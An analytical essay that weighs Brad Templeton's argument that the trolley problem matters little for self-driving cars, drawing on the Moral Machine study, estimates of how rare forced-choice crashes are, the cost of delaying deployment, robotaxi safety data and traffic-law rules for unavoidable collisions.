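# Brad Templeton's argument that the trolley problem is irrelevant to robocars

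## The trolley problem, the Moral Machine and Templeton's objection

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments about whether, and how, one may cause one death to prevent several. Philosophers have argued over it since 1967. In the 2010s it took on a second life in discussions of self-driving cars, as a question about whom a car should hit when it cannot avoid hitting someone. Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who worked on Google's self-driving car project, has objected to that second use since 2013. Templeton holds that the question, gripping as it is, draws attention away from the problems that the makers of robocars have to solve. ("Robocar" is Templeton's word for a car that drives itself without human supervision.)

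### Foot, Thomson and the runaway tram

The British philosopher Philippa Foot set out the first version of the trolley problem in a 1967 paper on the ethics of abortion. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track to another. Five men are working on the first track and one man on the second, and anyone on the track the tram takes will be killed. Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer toward the one man. Foot compared this with other cases in which killing one person would save several. Doctors could kill a healthy person and use the body for spare parts to save several patients, or a judge could frame and execute an innocent man to stop a mob from killing its hostages. Hardly anyone accepts either, so the number of deaths cannot be all that matters, and Foot wanted to know what else does.

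Foot answered that the duty not to harm people is stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will kill someone whichever way the tram goes, so the conflict is between two duties not to harm, and the driver should kill fewer people. A doctor who leaves the healthy person alone kills nobody but fails to help the five, which is bad, but not bad enough to justify killing someone to save them.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in papers of 1976 and 1985, found cases that this answer does not fit. Suppose the choice falls to a bystander next to a lever. A bystander who does nothing kills no one, so by Foot's reasoning the bystander should not pull the lever, yet most people think pulling it is permissible. Now suppose the bystander is on a footbridge, behind a very large man whose body would stop the trolley. According to Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project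 is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, most philosophers think it wrong to push him and non-philosophers tend to agree, but the reason it is wrong is controversial.

In such pairs, philosophers keep the numbers at one against five and change a single feature, such as who created the threat or whether the plan requires the victim's body. If the verdict changes, that feature probably matters morally. Philosophers did not design the cases to give tram drivers a rule. Thomson warned that even the thesis that killing is worse than letting die "cannot be used in any simple, mechanical way in order to yield conclusions". Robin Hill, who teaches computer science at the University of Wyoming, quotes this line against the idea that engineers could "solve" the trolley problem.

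Templeton does not object to using the trolley problem in the classroom. *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* (2019) uses the cases to explain why people who refuse to trade one life for another will willingly impose small risks on strangers by driving. But in Templeton's retelling a villain has tied the victims to the tracks, and *Yikes* (2016) uses this to suggest that whoever built the trap is to blame. Foot's tram case has no villain and is just an accident, as a reader pointed out under the 2019 essay, and in that respect it resembles a road crash more closely than Templeton allows.

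### From trams to cars

By 2012 people were asking the same sort of question about cars. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The Tunnel Problem* describes an early example, devised by the philosopher Jason Millar. A driverless car is approaching a tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child wanders into the entrance. The car can go on and kill the child, or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill the person in the car. A human driver would react by reflex, but somebody may have to decide months earlier what a driverless car will do, and that is most of what makes the automotive version feel new.

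Bogost (2018), in *The Atlantic*, called the trolley problem the standard device for asking moral questions about self-driving cars. By January 2017 it had also supplied the plot of an episode of the CBS drama *Bull*, which Ethics Alarms' *Self driving car ethics* (2017) criticized in detail. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* recounts a similar real case, a 2014 crash in Ithaca, New York, in which a truck driver whose brakes failed on a hill had to choose between hitting construction workers and hitting a café. He chose the café, and the crash killed a bartender.

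Psychologists then began to ask the public. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2016) reported six studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants approved of "utilitarian" cars, which sacrifice their own passengers when that serves the greater good, and wanted other people to buy them. For themselves, they preferred a car that protects its passengers no matter what. They also disapproved of a law that would enforce the utilitarian kind. Participants were giving opinions about hypothetical cars, and none of them had to spend money on one. Still, Templeton could hardly disagree with the paper's conclusion that a rule meant to save lives in such crashes might lead to more deaths overall if it put people off buying a safer machine.

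In June 2016 the same three researchers and several colleagues launched the Moral Machine, an MIT website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in imagined crashes. Visitors judged the crashes in sets of 13. A typical picture showed a car whose brakes had suddenly failed and the outcomes if it stayed on course or swerved. Each outcome killed one group of one to five characters and spared another, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they found preferable.

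In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) describe how software generated the dilemmas in sets of thirteen. One dilemma in each set was entirely random. The other twelve included two each for sex, age, physical fitness, social status, species (humans or pets) and the number of lives. Every dilemma also varied at random who would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was riding in the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These nine factors produce roughly 26 million possible dilemmas, far too many for an ordinary survey, so the team wanted a website that would go viral.

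The *Nature* paper draws on 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much it changed a character's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else in the scene. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' chance of being spared was 0.49 higher than old characters', which means that visitors choosing between the two saved the young about three times in four. Preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers, or for keeping the car on course, were weak. Visitors also tended to favour women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over the homeless.

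The team sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Awad and colleagues did not propose programming these preferences directly into cars. They acknowledged that their respondents were self-selected, and they noted that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had ruled out any distinction by age in 2017, although the public strongly favoured sparing the young. They warned that governments that side with the commission should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

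### What Templeton claims

Templeton came to cars from software and online publishing, having founded the electronic newspaper ClariNet and chaired the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The biography on Templeton's home page dates the move to 2007 and lists early work on Google's car team, consulting for large carmakers, advice to start-ups such as Zoox and Cruise, and a long-running website and blog on robocars. So Templeton knows first-hand how developers spend their time, but has also worked for firms that benefit if the cars arrive soon.

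The objection is older than the Moral Machine. Templeton first made it at length in October 2013, in *Enough with the Trolley problem, already*, a response to the many press articles applying trolley cases to robocars. In *Let the policymakers handle the "trolley" problems* (2016), he proposed that regulators answer the question so that developers don't have to. Robohub carried the piece on 10 June 2016 as *Letting policymakers handle the trolley problem*. *Yikes* followed that October, after President Obama had discussed the matter in an interview with *Wired*. The 2019 *Forbes* essay, published while new findings about a fatal Uber test crash were in the news, shifts from whom a car should hit to how much risk road testing may impose.

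Templeton states the thesis most carefully in the 2013 essay, granting that the dilemmas are morbidly fascinating, that they will affect law, liability and public opinion, and that programmers will take them up "at some distant future point". But Templeton denies that they rank "anywhere high on the list of important issues and questions". Three years later, Templeton describes handling these crashes well as "a version 2 feature, not a version 1 feature", because such crashes are extremely rare, traffic law already requires a car to keep to its right of way (the part of the road it may lawfully use ahead of others), and people will die on the roads while developers work on the puzzle. Templeton calls the last of these the "meta-trolley problem".

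Some people did put the dilemma near the top of the list, as Templeton's objection assumes. A January 2015 essay from Stanford CIS (2015), the law school's Center for Internet and Society, complains that journalists, regulators and academics had asked its author "who to kill" more than any other question in late 2014. It adds that an influential working group had briefly named the trolley problem as one of the most significant barriers to fully automated vehicles.

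Templeton's thesis varies a little. Replying to readers, he writes in 2016 that "the only winning move is not to play", and in 2019 that the trolley problem "has no real world application in designing software". Taken literally, these claims go well beyond his essays, which leave the feature to version 2 and so imply that it has some application. Perhaps he means only that the classroom cases are useless to programmers, while the crashes that resemble them will need attention one day. The rarity of such crashes and the harm of delaying robocars are reasons to postpone the work, but they don't show that it is unnecessary, so the modest thesis that the work can wait is the one to test.

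### The quarrel over the Moral Machine

Templeton calls the MIT site "a misleading exercise", first because its dilemma relies on brake failure. In *Yikes* Templeton says of such failures, "That won't happen to robocars -- ever." The designs have two independent braking systems, and the car tests them each time it slows down and goes in for repair at the first sign of trouble. "Ever" is too strong, and a few sentences later Templeton softens it to "ridiculously unlikely". More importantly, the dilemma can arise without brake failure. Templeton told a reader in 2015 that tires can supply a little under 1 g of deceleration. Even at a full 1 g, a car travelling at 30 miles an hour needs about nine metres to stop, so it could hit someone who steps out five metres ahead even if its brakes work perfectly. Templeton's better reply is that robocars will slow down for crosswalks and blind corners,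 which makes such situations rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

Templeton also asks people who publish artificial scenarios to say how artificial they are, and thinks it wrong to exploit public fear of machines that decide who dies. Axios' *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs* (2019) similarly suggests that coverage of the experiments "may be contributing to public distrust". The complaint about artificiality has some force, since Awad and colleagues themselves call it technologically unrealistic that every scene fixed with complete certainty who the characters were and who would die. The complaint about fear is plausible but has little evidence behind it, and Templeton himself gives some evidence against it. Tesla's share price rose for two months after the first deaths involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system.

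Furey and Hill make a stronger version of the point about fear, though they are writing about the MIT project and not about Templeton. They say the site shows people only cases in which saving the most lives seems to be all that morality requires. They argue that if visitors had also seen the footbridge case, or one in which a lever would divert a trolley from five strangers towards their own four children, they would have seen that saving the larger number is not always right. The supposed conflict between a moral car and a car that people will buy would then disappear. Furey and Hill conclude that the project itself created much of the conflict, turned people against the cars, and will cause unnecessary deaths if nobody corrects it.

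Part of this criticism is unfair. Visitors to the Moral Machine could and did favour pedestrians who crossed legally, which reflects much the same intuition that Furey and Hill draw from a case about a passenger without a seatbelt. Furey and Hill are right that family ties were missing. Awad and colleagues concede this, but say that their earlier work, on Americans only, found no strong effect from them. As evidence of harm, Furey and Hill cite a surge of attention to the subject around 2016 and the project's place at the top of Google's results for the ethics of self-driving cars. This shows that the site was famous, but not that it scared anyone away from robocars.

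Jaques, in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, accepts the engineers' complaints about rare cases and a nervous public but thinks they miss the main fault. "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy," Jaques writes. A visitor to the site who would swerve away from a baby and into an old man has made one choice about one crash. If every car followed that rule, old people could no longer safely cross a supermarket car park, while children could run about in it as they pleased. Jaques argues that the right question is what sort of world a rule creates when every car follows it, and that the site obscures this question by showing one crash at a time.

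This is the deepest of the criticisms, though the car-park example relies on an unjustified assumption. Old people would be in constant danger there only if cars constantly had to choose between young and old, and Jaques has just agreed with engineers who say that they almost never will. The objection to the ranking itself still holds, because a published rule that the old count for less would be an insult and an injustice even if no car ever acted on it. Jaques's test also applies to everyone's rules. Jaques says that a rule of hitting jaywalkers because they broke the law amounts to the death penalty for jaywalking, and Templeton, who would have cars stay in lane in that situation, needs to answer this.

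The Moral Machine's makers have defended it in several places. "Crowdsourcing moral machines", their 2020 article, which Robin Hill quotes, argues that realistic crashes would involve so many factors that no one could tell which ones had influenced people's judgments, or draw any lesson beyond the particular crash. This is sound as a point about experimental method, and philosophers have long preferred bare cases for the same reason. Hill replies that the results describe what people think and cannot establish what a car ought to do. The makers mostly agree, but not consistently. Furey and Hill point to a paper in which members of the team fed the answers of 1.3 million visitors into an algorithm and described the result as a system that could arguably make "credible decisions on ethical dilemmas".

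Awad and colleagues reply that "we need to agree beforehand" on how to resolve these dilemmas, however rare they are. This supports having an answer at some point, but it does not address Templeton's question of what else should wait while people look for one.

Iyad Rahwan, one of the three researchers behind the 2016 studies, argued differently in an interview with Muoio, in *This MIT professor says there is still one huge challenge*. He admitted that the scenes look unrealistic, but said that what matters is "the overall principle that an algorithm has to use to decide relative risk". Azim Shariff, another of the three, gave Inside Science an example. A car's position on the road hardly ever looks like a moral choice, but over millions or billions of such situations it will affect whether more cyclists or more passengers die. Shariff calls this the "statistical trolley problem". It is much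 the strongest argument anyone on the team has made for the project, because it does not depend on strange crashes. It fits the experiment less well, because the Moral Machine removed all uncertainty from its scenes. Its 39.61 million answers are about certain deaths, and people who would save a child rather than an old man from certain death may have quite different views on how much room a car should give a bicycle.

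## How rare the dilemma is, and what waiting to solve it would cost

Templeton argues for leaving forced-choice crashes to version 2, starting with the fact that they are rare. In these crashes, someone will be hurt whatever the car does, but the car can choose whom. Templeton thinks that human drivers almost never face one, and that robocars will face even fewer because they drive cautiously and have backup brakes. Handling those few well would take perception that ordinary driving doesn't need, such as counting the people in a group or noticing a motorcyclist's helmet. Developing it takes time, and if robocars have to wait for it, people will go on dying in ordinary crashes that the cars could have prevented. Most of this argument holds up reasonably well, but its weak point is the assumption that robocars would have to wait.

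### One case in 100 billion miles

In the June 2016 essay that Robohub carried, Templeton first says the dilemma comes up once in a billion miles, then admits "I don't actually know how often it comes up" and guesses that once in 100 billion is closer. A typical person drives about 500,000 miles in a lifetime, so at that rate there would be one case in 200,000 lifetimes, or about 30 a year in the United States. By October, in *Yikes*, he had changed his guess to once in "hundreds of billions of miles, if not more".

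Human drivers in the US kill about 12 people per billion miles, so the guess of one dilemma per 100 billion miles means one for every 1,200 deaths. Worldwide, people drive some 12 trillion miles a year, according to an estimate in Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?*, and about 1.2 million die in crashes. At the guessed rate, there would be 120 dilemmas a year, or one for every 10,000 deaths. Templeton uses similar ratios, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, when he argues against delay.

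Templeton has no data for his guess and doesn't claim to. In *Yikes* he asks academics to search the accident records and count such crashes. His own evidence is that a crash like this would make a good news story, and he had yet to read one. This is weak evidence because the Ithaca truck crash, two years earlier, fits the description, and most cases would never become news stories. A driver who swerves on reflex may not realise there was a choice, and a crash report is more likely to record what the car hit than what it could have hit instead. Templeton also allows that robocars might be able to choose in situations where no human could, so even a careful count of human crashes might underestimate how often robocars would face the dilemma.

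Developers' early experience is also little help in estimating how rare the dilemma is. Freewheeling quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's cars, as saying that "we have yet to encounter one of these problems". But even if the dilemma were a hundred times as common as Templeton guesses, a test fleet would have needed to drive about a billion miles to encounter one.

Critics of the general rarity argument tend to reply that rare events still happen when people drive enough. Freewheeling points out that one case per 12 billion miles would still mean 1,000 a year worldwide. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, rejects the rarity argument in a footnote for a similar reason, and adds that programmers must make the car do something when a collision is unavoidable. Both points are correct and defeat the claim that the dilemma is irrelevant, but they do little against Templeton's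 claim about priorities. A thousand cases a year is less than 0.1 per cent of the number of road deaths, and programming the car to brake hard in its own lane already meets the requirement that it do something.

### The bus on the bridge

Robocars should meet fewer dilemmas than human drivers do, partly because they have spare brakes. In *Yikes*, Templeton also describes duplicate steering systems, constant measurement of the road's grip, and shared maps that let the first car to reach an unmarked construction zone warn all the others. In his January 2015 Stanford essay, *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, Bryant Walker Smith had likewise expected that prudent driving would mostly prevent such situations or let the car stop quickly when they arose.

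Even a car with perfect sensors and instant reactions could not avoid every crash. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), Noah Goodall borrows from robotics the idea of an "inevitable collision state", a position from which every possible movement ends in a crash. A car waiting at a traffic light with vehicles on all sides is in one as soon as a distracted truck driver comes up too fast behind it. Goodall, a transportation researcher in Virginia, was writing about automated cars in general and doesn't mention Templeton.

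Goodall's best-known example takes place on a two-lane bridge. A bus coming the other way suddenly veers into the automated car's lane, and the car has three options:

- It can veer left and go off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only the car.
- It can hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash involving both vehicles.
- It can try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus swings back into its own lane, which is unlikely, nobody crashes. If it doesn't, the two vehicles collide off-centre, and this is more dangerous than meeting head-on.

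Goodall suggests that the car could score each path X by its expected severity, f(X) = Σ s(x)P(x|X). The car multiplies the severity of each possible outcome x, s(x), by its probability on that path, P(x|X), and adds up the results. Suppose a severe crash counts as 10 and a moderate one as 6. Squeezing past then beats the head-on crash only if the bus has a better than 40 per cent chance of swinging back. If a moderate crash counts as 8, because there are passengers on the bus, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. Estimating the probabilities is the hard technical problem, but somebody also has to make the moral decision of whether a moderate crash counts as 6 or 8.

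The example shows that a car that isn't at fault can face a choice of this kind. It also shows that Templeton's preferred rule of keeping to one's lane wouldn't settle every case, since the car might try either of the last two options without crossing into the other lane. The example doesn't show how often buses do this.

Himmelreich, a philosopher and critic of trolley cases, doubts that the dilemma can arise in practice. It requires that a collision be unavoidable and that the car still have enough control to determine who is hurt. He told Justice Everywhere, in *On the Ethics of Self-Driving Cars*, that this combination "looks pretty impossible to me". If something in the car has broken badly enough to make a crash certain, the steering has probably failed too. If the car works and a pedestrian steps out at low speed, Himmelreich argues, the car may have time to choose, but the harms are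 unequal, because the pedestrian might die while a passenger driven into a wall might only be injured. At a speed that would kill the passenger, there is probably no time to choose. Templeton had made the point about broken cars in 2016, when he predicted that robocars' failures would be strange ones that left the car less able to pick a target.

The paper is rightly more cautious than the interview, because the argument is weaker at high speed. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance a car needs to move two metres sideways grows only in proportion to speed. With 1 g of grip for both braking and steering, a car at 30 miles an hour needs 9 metres to stop and almost as much to swerve, so if it can't stop in time, it can hardly steer clear either. At 60 miles an hour it needs about 37 metres to stop but only 17 to swerve, so if an obstacle appears between those distances,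 the car can't stop in time but can still steer elsewhere. Real cars need more room for both, but Goodall also notes that at highway speeds braking and swerving together often work better than braking alone. Himmelreich's argument is therefore strongest on city streets, where most of the pedestrians are, and weakest on a fast road with a bus coming the other way. It is a good reason to expect few dilemmas. Keeling (2019) argues in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that a case could matter even if it never occurred, but that is a separate question.

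### What the car would have to see

Many proposed dilemmas require the car to have information about its potential victims. Templeton objects that the cars of 2016 lacked this information and had no other reason to collect it. A car might not be able to tell two pedestrians from three, but the difference didn't matter because it had to avoid them in either case. Counting the people inside another vehicle was even harder. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, could hardly detect a helmet. Cars that rely on detailed maps had no maps of the sidewalks or cliff edges that they would steer toward in some scenarios. In his 2013 essay, *Enough with the Trolley problem, already*, Templeton says a car needn't even tell a dog from a crawling baby, as long as it hits neither.

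A reader objected in 2018 that cars would soon have to tell children from adults anyway, since a careful driver slows down more for a child. Templeton replied that slowing down for a child is quite different from choosing whom to kill. If a car slows down because it mistakes a short adult for a child, it loses a second or two, but killing its passenger because of the same mistake would be terrible. This is a good answer, and it applies well beyond children, because a rule that ranks victims needs far more reliable perception than a rule that only makes the car careful.

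The premise is dated, though. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, calls a combination of different sensors "indispensable" in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) and says that cameras alone "aren't enough". A car with good cameras as well as lidar is better able to see a helmet than one relying on the lidar images Templeton had in mind. More importantly, the effort required depends on the rule. The bridge case requires only a view about how to weigh a bad crash against a chance of a worse one, not knowledge of anyone's age or headgear. Templeton's argument is therefore much stronger against elaborate rankings of victims than against simple rules.

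### The arithmetic of delay

According to *Yikes*, the number of dilemmas per death is what matters in the meta-trolley problem, where delaying robocars leads to deaths. The slow spread of robocars doesn't change this ratio, since a small fleet prevents fewer deaths but also meets fewer dilemmas.

Round numbers show how lopsided the choice is. Suppose that 40,000 people a year die on American roads and that robocars would halve the toll. A year's delay then costs 20,000 lives. Once the cars arrive, 20,000 people a year still die, and at one dilemma per 1,000 deaths there are 20 dilemmas. If a better choice saves one life each time, the delay saves 20 lives a year and takes 1,000 years to repay. The result depends heavily on the guess about rarity, but the guess would have to be wildly wrong to reverse it:

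| Dilemmas per death | Lives saved per year by better choices | Years to repay one year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 10 |

Templeton concludes that "you should not accept any delay", which is slightly too strong. Better choices in the dilemma would save 400 people over 20 years, enough to justify waiting about a week. But developers can also release the cars first and improve the software afterwards. If the improvement came five years after release, waiting for it would have saved at most 100 lives, which justifies a delay of less than two days.

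His later figures are less consistent. In *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, which drew its first comments in January 2019, Templeton estimates that a year's delay would lead to 10,000 to 20,000 American deaths and a day's delay to 30 to 80. Dividing the yearly figures by 365 gives 27 to 55 deaths a day.

*Trolleys, Risk and Consequences* (2019) switches to micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Templeton estimates that driving creates about 0.1 micromorts per mile worldwide and 0.013 in the United States. He puts the world's driving at 1.7 light years a year, or about 10 trillion miles, which comes to 2.7 billion micromorts a day. Halving this risk would save about 1.4 billion a day, close to Templeton's first figure of 1.5 billion for a day's delay. Near the end of the essay his figure is 3 billion, slightly more than the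 total daily risk from driving. The cause may be a slip between the two figures, where he equates "twice as safe as humans in the US" with 1/250th of a micromort per mile. That rate is more like three times as safe, and replacing every driver in the world with such a car would save about 2.6 billion micromorts a day.

Templeton's estimate for the risk of testing is too low. He allows 100,000 micromorts for the prototypes' entire testing, which he assumes covers 10 million miles, even if they were "grossly unsafe drivers". At the average American risk, driving that far comes to 130,000. An Uber test car had also killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in March 2018, and one expected death equals a million micromorts. These errors don't change the conclusion, because even ten deaths in testing would equal 10 million micromorts, less than one per cent of those from a single day's delay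 on the lower of Templeton's two figures.

### Does the work have to hold up the cars?

All of this arithmetic assumes that robocars are delayed until the dilemma is solved. In 2013 Templeton aimed the argument at lawyers and lawmakers who might say that nobody should deploy robocars until there was a satisfactory answer, and it works against them. By late 2016 he thought that this view was "a very common sentiment", and he feared that federal guidance, although nominally voluntary, would make companies liable for questions they had not answered.

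But philosophers and lawyers can argue over a rule while engineers improve the brakes, so thinking about the dilemma need not delay the cars. Templeton himself expects many companies to work on some of these cases because they fear public opinion. Smith suggests giving weights to a few general instructions, such as slowing down, avoiding humans and staying in the lane, and accepting that they will sometimes fail. Even a simple rule requires work, including the legal review, certification and documentation that Templeton lists, but this takes much less than a year of everyone's time. The meta-trolley argument is therefore a strong reason not to make deployment wait for an answer, but it gives little reason to stop looking for one in the meantime.

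Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, calls the general form of the delay argument "perhaps the strongest" objection to research on the ethics of automated cars. One of Goodall's replies is that total deaths could fall while some people face more danger, for instance if fewer motorists but more cyclists died. Another is that the public will trust the cars only if they behave acceptably, so neglecting ethics could itself cause delay.

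Distrust can stop a fleet. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts how the robotaxi company Cruise paid a crash victim roughly $10 million and was fined by California regulators, who concluded that it had been less than truthful about the crash. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024. Uber halted its tests after Herzberg's death and had resumed only limited ones 18 months later. Templeton accepts that distrust matters, and in the utilitarian essay he calls public backlash one of the largest factors in the calculation. But Cruise lost trust over its honesty and Uber over the basic competence of its testing, not over how their cars had chosen between victims. Freewheeling recalls that when a Mercedes-Benz executive did answer the dilemma in 2016, saying that its cars would put their passengers first, the company withdrew the statement a week later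 after a public outcry. Goodall is right that trust matters, but these episodes suggest that a company earns it by avoiding ordinary crashes and telling the truth about them.

Robocars may not be the only way to save these lives. At a conference in 2025, an interviewer asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robot. Mawakana said it would, and that the company plans for "when" one happens, not "whether". In November 2025, Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* called this a false choice, because protected bicycle lanes, speed limiters and automatic emergency braking could prevent the deaths without anyone having to accept a smaller number of them.

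This is a fair answer to Templeton and others who say that delaying robocars condemns thousands to death, but it is a weaker objection to his ranking of priorities. If protected lanes halved the deaths caused by human drivers and robocars alike, a year's delay would lead to 10,000 more deaths, but there would also be half as many dilemmas, so the solution would still need 1,000 years to save as many lives as the delay lost. Technology that helps only human drivers weakens the argument more, because it narrows the safety gap between them and robocars. If it cut deaths caused by human drivers to 25,000 a year while those caused by robocars stayed at 20,000, the solution would need 250 years, which is still a long time. Templeton calls such driver aids "perhaps the largest modifier" of his numbers.

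### What the robotaxis have done so far

When Goodall and Templeton began writing, the benefits of robocars were hypothetical. Goodall cited a calculation that an automated car would need to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo had come close to that distance by September 2026, with 271 million driverless miles, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). The company claims its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over those miles, a reduction of 82 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo also claims a 95 per cent reduction in serious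 crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

Those are the company's own figures. In a separate comparison over roughly 50 million miles, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception, and Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, warns that crash data for autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Even so, the company's comparison and the Institute's both favour Waymo. Loupia adds that Waymo's advantage is larger for pedestrians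 and cyclists, which is some evidence against Goodall's worry that they might be put at risk to make everyone else safer.

Schneier's December 2025 post *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares self-driving cars to a drug so effective that doctors end the trial early and give it to everyone. It also cites an author who thinks a drug trial with as many deaths as the testing of autonomous vehicles would have been halted. But a drug trial compares deaths with and without the drug, and on that test Waymo's injury record so far favours the neurosurgeon. Deaths are rarer, and the evidence on them is less settled. By Waymo's own figures, there would have been 841 more injury crashes over 271 million miles if it had kept its cars off the road until philosophers agreed. Templeton's guess implies about 0.003 dilemmas over the same distance, or about three if the guess is a thousand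 times too low.

Crash rates can't show whether any car faced a forced choice, because they don't include what else it could have hit. The best-known robotaxi failures were not dilemmas of this kind. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian down the street, and the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of Waymo concerns how its cars behave around school buses, which is an ordinary matter of traffic law. Finding a forced choice would require going through the serious crashes one by one and working out which paths were still open to the car. With human drivers, that would be largely guesswork. Robotaxis record what their sensors detect, so the count that Templeton asked for in 2016 is now much easier to make.

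## Following traffic law and letting regulators decide the rest

In a forced-choice crash, Templeton wants the car to do what he thinks traffic law already requires of human drivers. It should brake as hard as it can without skidding, stay in its right of way, and swerve at the last second only if that is safe. He wants regulators to decide what the car should do where the law gives no answer.

### Jaywalkers ahead and a driver in the other lane

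In *Enough with the Trolley problem, already*, Templeton imagines a choice between three jaywalkers in the car's path and one person in the oncoming lane. He argues that the car should stay in its lane, mainly because of liability. In a second version with five jaywalkers, the car's maker would face huge liability if the car swerved and hit a woman driving properly in her own lane. The company might owe much less, or nothing, for hitting the jaywalkers, because they were partly or wholly to blame for being there.

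Templeton also gives two engineering reasons. He estimates in an article for Robohub that developers put 99 per cent of their effort into making cars drive safely where they belong, so a car that leaves the road is doing something its makers have barely tested. The car is also worse at recognising people on a sidewalk, where it doesn't normally drive, so it can't be as sure that the sidewalk is empty. These are good reasons not to swerve onto a sidewalk, but they matter less in the jaywalker example. Any car has to watch oncoming traffic constantly, so the argument there rests mostly on liability.

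Templeton's rule depends on where people are, not on what they did, so it differs from Jaques's death penalty for jaywalking, though it may resemble it. The car brakes equally hard whether or not the person ahead is at fault, and it would also stay in its lane for a cyclist whom somebody else had knocked into the road. This answers the charge of punishment but weakens the argument from liability, since the cyclist did nothing that would reduce what the company would have to pay.

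The rule also departs from Foot's verdict that the tram driver should steer toward the smaller number. One possible defence is that the woman in the oncoming lane has a right to be there and the jaywalkers do not, whereas Foot's single workman had no better claim to safety than the other five. A reader of the 2013 essay went further and said they would never kill someone outside the car's path, even to save a million people in that path. Templeton replied that this answer is common but far from universal, and that following the law is "sort of an answer to the question, but mostly un-asks it".

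Under Templeton's rule of following traffic law, a car that hits three people instead of one still does so because of a rule that somebody chose. Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer who has worked with Ford on these cases, makes the general point in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that a car will behave in some way when a collision is unavoidable, whether its makers designed that behaviour or it emerged from other rules. It is therefore fair to ask what the car would do. Templeton's rule does avoid any need to count or compare the victims, which is a real advantage when the car can't do either reliably.

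### What the law requires

Templeton's account of the law is too strict about empty lanes. In 2013 he predicted that cars wouldn't swerve into oncoming lanes, "even ones that appear to be empty". But *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022), which Gerdes wrote with the Ford team, cites a California ruling that drivers must swerve as well as brake if that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. Texas's highest criminal court has held that drivers may leave their lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist when it is prudent to do so. Drivers who break the traffic code can also plead necessity. In Florida they must show, among other things, that the danger was imminent, that they had no reasonable alternative, and that the harm they avoided outweighed the harm they caused.

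D'Amato and colleagues turn this body of law into instructions for the software that plans the car's path over roughly the next ten seconds. They define a "duty of care envelope" around the car, which is the minimum distance it has a duty to keep from everyone else. The car normally obeys the traffic code and keeps others outside the envelope. If it predicts a collision it can't lawfully avoid, it may break the code, provided it brings nobody new inside the envelope and can return to lawful driving or a safe state afterwards.

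Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a robocar on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the robocar crosses the line. If another car is coming, the robocar stays in its lane and brakes as hard as possible, even though it may hit the pedestrian. Templeton also says it should brake in its lane when there is oncoming traffic. Crossing into the empty lane contradicts his 2013 prediction but fits what he told a reader two years later, that the car should swerve if it safely can.

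Gerdes defends the approach as a social contract. People who follow traffic law expect to travel safely, so a car should resolve a conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. This justifies staying in lane better than the company's legal bills do, because it gives the oncoming driver a reason to accept the rule.

A drawback of the Ford principles is that they count every collision as equally bad, however mild. Read strictly, they forbid a car to scrape the side of an oncoming vehicle even if that would save the pedestrian's life. A court applying the necessity defence would compare the two harms and might well excuse the scrape. D'Amato and colleagues accept that their principles won't always produce the best outcome, and they doubt that a car can predict how severe a collision will be. That is a fair reason for caution, but telling a scrape from a fatal collision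 is easier than most such predictions.

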